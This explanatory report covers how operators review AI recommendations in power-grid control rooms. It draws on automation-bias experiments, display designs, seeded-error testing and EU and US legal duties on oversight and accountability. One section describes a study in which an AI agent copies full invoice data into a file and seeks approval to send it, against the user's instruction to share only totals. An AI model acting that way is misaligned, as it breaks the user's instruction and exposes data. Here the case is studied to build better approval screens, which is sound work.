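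Asking operators to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation may not improve their performance, because people who do so also reject more good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

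This trade-off suits flagged recommendations better than routine ones because an operator who disagrees with the AI is more likely to be right about a flagged one. An extra minute on each of the 59 flagged cases would take about an hour a day, so a utility might reserve the method for load shedding. Before seeing the tool's plan, the operator could answer two questions on screen, whether the overload is real and whether rerouting is possible, without working out a full plan.

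### Explanations and confidence scores

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easier to check. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. People over-relied on the AI less when its explanation made checking the route easy compared with solving the maze. With the grid tool, an operator can check "opening line 14 will move 90 megawatts to line 15, which has 300 to spare" in seconds. A chart of the 20 variables that most influenced the model is much harder to check.

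Confidence scores have similar limits. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that seeing a score helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same cases. However, in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing people a calibrated probability did raise accuracy.

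Reid and colleagues add that confidence figures from language models are often inaccurate. Calibration is least dependable when the inputs are outside the training range, so in those cases the screen should show something like "no similar cases in the training data" instead of "94% confident".

### Telling the operator why the case was escalated

Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested what to tell people when an AI defers a case to them. Participants looking for animals in wildlife photographs were more accurate when the software told them that the AI had deferred but did not show its prediction. This supports asking operators for their judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation, at least when the AI is unsure.

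The experiment tested telling operators that a recommendation had been escalated, but not telling them why. Giving the reason should save time, because an operator who knows that the load forecast is outside the training range can start with the load meters. It would also be easy to show, since the software already identifies which check the recommendation failed. But a reason could narrow the operator's attention. An operator who confirms that the forecast is sound may approve the recommendation without noticing that a line is out of service. A short list of checks for every escalated recommendation would reduce this risk.

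### Showing several options

When the screen shows only one plan, the operator focuses on whether to accept or reject it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that software instead give the evidence for and against each option and let the person choose. Miller accepted that recommendations may still be better for decisions made at scale, which would include most routine switching.

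Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called the weight of evidence to do this:

weight = log [P(evidence | option) / P(evidence | other options)]

A piece of evidence has a positive weight if it supports the option and a negative weight if it counts against it. Suppose the operator thinks an overload reading is equally likely to come from a real overload or a faulty meter. The meter at the far end of the line agrees with the first meter in 90% of real overloads but only 5% of meter faults. Agreement is therefore 18 times as likely if the overload is real, and the odds of a real overload go from even to 18 to 1. Weights from independent pieces of evidence add up, so the screen can show how much each piece contributes.

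In two experiments, people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw the evidence for all three options, without a recommendation, were more accurate and less likely to follow the AI's mistakes than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence. But they were also slightly more likely to disagree with the AI when it was right.

Kornowicz got a different result with 375 people who each estimated the chance that four individuals had above-median incomes. The error score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

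| What people saw | Error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error score were not statistically significant, but people who had evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer than those who saw only a recommendation. When people had to request the evidence, only 63% looked at both sides every time. The two studies used different tasks and displays, and four estimates per person is a small sample, so it is still unclear whether the method improves decisions.

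A version of it is already in use in the Netherlands. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that the Dutch transmission operator TenneT uses to plan the next day's switching on part of its 110-kilovolt grid. The software scores each plan on five objectives: the load on the lines in normal operation, the load after the loss of any one component, and three measures of how much switching the plan needs. The full method selects 20 to 30 plans that differ in useful ways. A table shows the highest line loading in each hour, in yellow or red if it passes a warning threshold. The operator can then open the detailed results and choose a plan.

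Simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. But computing new plans every day took too long, and the new plans could overload the operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan before using it. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist of plans. The software recalculates their effects each day. The list changes much less often, and only after engineers evaluate new plans with the operators.

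*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as an application of Miller's idea that reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. That is plausible, but Viebahn and colleagues report no test of whether operators made better decisions with it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. This would combine several options with judgement-first review.

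Operators can improve the options as well as choose among them. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed an operator possible grid arrangements and asked which ones the operator would refuse to use, and why. They then turned the answers into constraints for the software. Operators should reject fewer plans as a result, although this could also turn an operator's habits into rules that exclude good but unfamiliar plans.

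Comparing options takes time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the method for high-stakes decisions where the person has time to explore. TenneT's operators have an evening to compare options, but an operator with ten minutes to decide on a load shed could probably compare three plans, not 30.

### Approval screens that show the combined effect

An action that is harmless alone can cause harm in combination with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

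The researchers designed a screen that shows the user's instruction, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In one example, it shows that the file contains raw invoice data and that approving the request will send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records that this statement is based on. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, making 960 decisions in total.

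| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, but the new one organised them differently. After statistical adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the benefit of reorganising the facts is uncertain. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

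The new screen doubled the review time compared with the short description and led people to reject more sound requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. In the earlier daily queue of about 50 sound recommendations and nine bad ones, the same changes in approval rates would stop about three more bad recommendations and block about three more sound ones. If only one request in 100 were unsafe, reviewers would block about 19 more sound requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped.

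In a grid control room, two switching actions might each be within limits but together leave a hospital on a single supply line. The screen for the second action should show this combined effect, which requires software that tracks it correctly. The people in this study saw only correct statements. When Hossain and colleagues tested their tracking software separately, it detected 89% of 120 violations. They note that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and recommend testing whether reviewers catch one.

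### Seeded errors

A utility can test its reviewers with planted errors, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Airports have long used the same method, called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it.

Seeded errors may also improve vigilance, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. If an improved AI leaves the operator with 51 flagged cases a day, one of them bad, adding five seeded errors raises the share of bad cases from 2% to 11%. Reviewing the seeded errors at five minutes each takes 25 minutes a day, which must fit within the time set aside for review.

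Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found an easier way to get a similar effect in a visual search task. After short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback, people missed fewer targets in later periods when targets were rare. A utility could try ten minutes of practice cases at the start of a shift, although nobody knows how well this would work for recommendations that take minutes to judge.

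The errors seeded to test operators have to resemble real mistakes. If every one is a recommendation to shed 5,000 megawatts instead of 500, the operators will catch them all and learn little. The utility should use errors from the tool's shadow trial and from past incidents, including some that look plausible. Operators should know that tests occur, but not when.

A seeded error could cut off real customers if an operator approves it, whereas a fake bomb in an X-ray image cannot harm an aircraft. The system that controls the breakers should therefore accept only commands with a valid digital signature, and the software that creates tests should be unable to sign commands. A "test" label alone is not enough because a software fault could remove it.

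A test can cause real harm even if its command is blocked. If the timer runs out during a test, the fallback could shed real load, so the software must exclude tests from the fallback. An operator who believes in a fake overload might also reroute power by hand. To prevent this, the utility should fake only the recommendation, keep all meter readings true, and reveal the test as soon as the operator decides. The software should also withdraw any test if the grid leaves its normal state. The utility should use a simulator for tests that need a fake emergency.

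### Simulator training and manual practice

Operators may check an AI more carefully if they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant using an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while others only learned that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but still did not check everything they should have.

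A simulator session should therefore include both plausible recommendations that are wrong and sound ones that look strange. If it includes only the wrong ones, operators may simply learn to reject more recommendations. The session can also cover load shedding, which operators rarely do in actual operation.

Practice without the AI should concentrate on deciding what to do. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. This qualifies Bainbridge's argument that control skills fade without use. It also suggests that grid operators need more practice at working out how to relieve an overload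 than at opening a breaker.

Training takes operators away from their shifts, and the utility must pay for cover. Using real cases from the review log can reduce the cost. An operator could spend half an hour a month deciding old cases without seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare those decisions with what happened.

### Measuring the quality of review

No single measure is enough, because operators can improve any one of them without reviewing better.

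| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors | How often operators stop a known-bad recommendation | Tests may be easier than real errors |
| Override rate | Whether operators ever change or reject anything | Does not show whether they were right |
| Time per decision | Whether they had time to check | A slow decision may only mean an interruption |
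| Later outcomes | Whether approved actions worked as predicted | Serious failures are too rare to count |

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but 20 tests leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.6), n is the number of tests (20) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 39% to 78%, which is precise enough to show that these operators fall short of the 90% implied by HSE's planning figure of one failure in ten. Twenty tests are too few to compare individuals, since ten operators would have had only two tests each. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) likewise recommended combining a large amount of data before using airport tests to assess a screener.

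Measuring an improvement takes many more tests. The utility would need about 150 seeded errors before the change and 150 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. At one a day, that would take about ten months. Small utilities could get results sooner by pooling their data.

Time per decision is available immediately. If opening the meter reading at the far end of a line takes 20 seconds and the median decision takes 12 seconds, operators approve or reject most recommendations without looking at the reading. The software can also record whether they opened it, which is better evidence of checking than time alone.

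The utility should report both the catch rate and the share of sound recommendations that operators reject, since an operator who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. Suppose a new screen raises the catch rate from 60% to 75% but also raises wrongful rejections from 5% to 15%. In the earlier queue, operators would reject between one and two more bad recommendations a day and about five more sound ones. The screen would be worth using for load shedding if wrongly approving a shed does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one, but probably not for optional switching that only reduces power losses.

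## What does the law require, and who answers for an approved mistake?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider that develops an AI system and the deployer that uses it. If a utility buys its load-shedding tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the utility is the deployer. The Act's articles on human oversight place no duties on the operator who approves a recommendation. They also cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk.

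### What the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

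Requiring operators to be aware that the AI can be wrong is a modest requirement. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, a warning about AI errors barely changed how often people followed wrong advice. A stop button is also not enough when a line is overloaded, so the safe state has to include a fallback.

The Act requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The Act does not require a second approver for a load shed that would cut off a hospital.

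### What the deployer must do

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must also tell its workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace.

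The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A utility should keep them for much longer, since Entergy went 11 years between two load sheds of the same type.

Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, a maximum workload or a required catch rate. An operator with 109 cases to review in an eight-hour shift arguably lacks the "necessary support", but a court or regulator would have to interpret the text that way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that effective oversight is hard to define and will be hard to test for.

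A utility can become a provider without writing any software if it changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If its engineers set up a general-purpose chatbot to recommend load sheds, the utility could therefore take on the design duties in Article 14 as well as its own.

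### When is an AI tool for the grid high-risk?

The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the deployer must also be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

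The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include several grid tools:

| What the tool does | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts energy demand, with safety functions handled separately | No |

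The same anomaly detector could fit both descriptions in the table. The operator's check does not determine which one applies, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft as also stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, rewrote the definition these examples depend on. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation does not have a safety function, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

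A tool that recommends load shedding to prevent equipment damage and a wider blackout would probably be high-risk under this definition, but one that only reduces power losses probably would not be, provided its mistakes could not overload a line. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

### Application dates and draft standards

The July regulation also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses that the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws.

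A tool in service before 2 December 2027 stays outside these duties until someone significantly changes its design, and the vendor may keep selling the unchanged model after that date. A utility could therefore run a load-shedding tool for years without the Act's oversight rules applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

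A draft European standard may make those rules more specific. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of the part on human oversight. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, intervention after an alert, testing for automation bias, and cases where a person cannot intervene in real time. DIN invited comments until 7 October 2026. If the EU formally adopts the standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the law, though they may comply in another way.

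### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Shedding load across a whole district would not normally fall under Article 22, but using AI to choose which customers to disconnect for unpaid bills probably would.

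Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having an employee merely sign every decision. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the score, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank could not explain the calculation.

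The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. But the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance on the score becomes too strong. A high rate of agreement, like a high approval rate, does not show whether anyone examined the files. Records of what the reviewer looked at would help to show whether someone did.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court was not convinced that their role had been much more than symbolic.

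Regulators have since paid more attention to reviewers' working conditions. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance that treats time pressure and unclear screens as threats to meaningful review. Britain wrote the test into law the same year. Under its own version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it.

### Rules for US grid and nuclear operators

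After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the US grid mandatory. NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They require the company running a transmission system to keep it reliable and to staff its real-time operating positions with certified people. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day, and the company pays them, not the operator on shift.

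These standards were not written for AI, but some of their definitions matter for it. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, which excludes a discussion of options. An AI's recommendation to shed load is therefore not an operating instruction until a person issues it as a command. The standards also provide for some actions without a human command, such as automatic load shedding by relays.

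The NERC, Idaho and joint-agency guidance described earlier is voluntary. A utility would not break any standard by ignoring NERC's advice to have an out-of-range AI defer to a person, but it might break one if the grid then exceeded its limits.

Nuclear rules bind individuals more directly. Under long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, only a licensed operator may handle the controls that directly change a reactor's power, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Anyone using other equipment that could affect the power level needs that operator's knowledge and consent. The NRC licenses each operator personally and can revoke the licence. In May 2025 the president ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, so a plant should check the current wording.

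The NRC's statements on AI are not binding. Its 2023 strategy describes four levels of AI use, from giving people insight to acting without human intervention. In September 2024, the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a paper on principles for developing AI for nuclear plants. The paper created no new requirements. An advisory system in a reactor control room would still need a licensed operator to carry out its advice.

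### A case of alleged mass approval

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off on refusals to pay for tests and treatments. Software called PxDx compared each claim with a list of approved diagnoses and passed mismatches to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the reviews took about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time.

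Cigna confirmed that it used PxDx but disputed the account. It said the software was a simple matching tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews happened after patients had received care.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors had rejected insurance claims without the individual review that the law and their insurance plans required. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the patients' legal claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that the doctors had failed to review the insurance claims or that Cigna had broken the law.

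The timing data are still strong evidence that the doctors did not open most of the files, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. The data do not show whether the denials were wrong. If the software matched the codes correctly and the plans excluded those tests, a careful doctor might have denied many of the same claims.

### Does a named approver preserve accountability?

Supporters of human approval argue that somebody has to answer for a serious decision, and a computer cannot. A named approver has a reason to look carefully, because their name is in the log. Investigators have someone to question, and the people affected have someone to object to. Without a named approver, the vendor can blame how the utility used the tool, and the utility can blame the vendor's model.

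In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the wrong person is often held responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish writes, the human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447, described earlier, after which much of the attention focused on the pilots.

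Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. The experiments on wrong AI advice described earlier support this conclusion. Green adds that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the assurance that a person will catch its mistakes. He argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

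In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver neglected a clear duty and so was not an innocent scapegoat, but only the driver faced criminal punishment for a failure that investigators attributed partly to Uber.

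The law can also put duties on the employer and the vendor, so the operator does not have to take the blame. The AI Act does this, and most large companies that break their duties as providers or deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FERC's fines also fall on companies, and the patients in California sued Cigna rather than its doctors.

The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. Another party's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to that person, so an operator's approval would not protect the vendor of a defective load-shedding tool. The directive covers harm to individuals but not a factory's lost production. The vendor may also use its contract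 to pass other losses to the utility.

These duties answer part of Elish's objection by making it harder for a company to shift blame onto its operator, but they do not stop an employer from dismissing that operator or a prosecutor from charging them. A fair inquiry would ask what the operator could realistically have done. If the utility sent nine hours of reviews to one person in an eight-hour shift, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the threshold and the staffing. An operator who approved the load shed without looking, despite having ten minutes, a working meter and the authority to refuse, should answer for that choice. The log has to record the queue length and the time available, as well as who approved, so that an inquiry can tell these cases apart.
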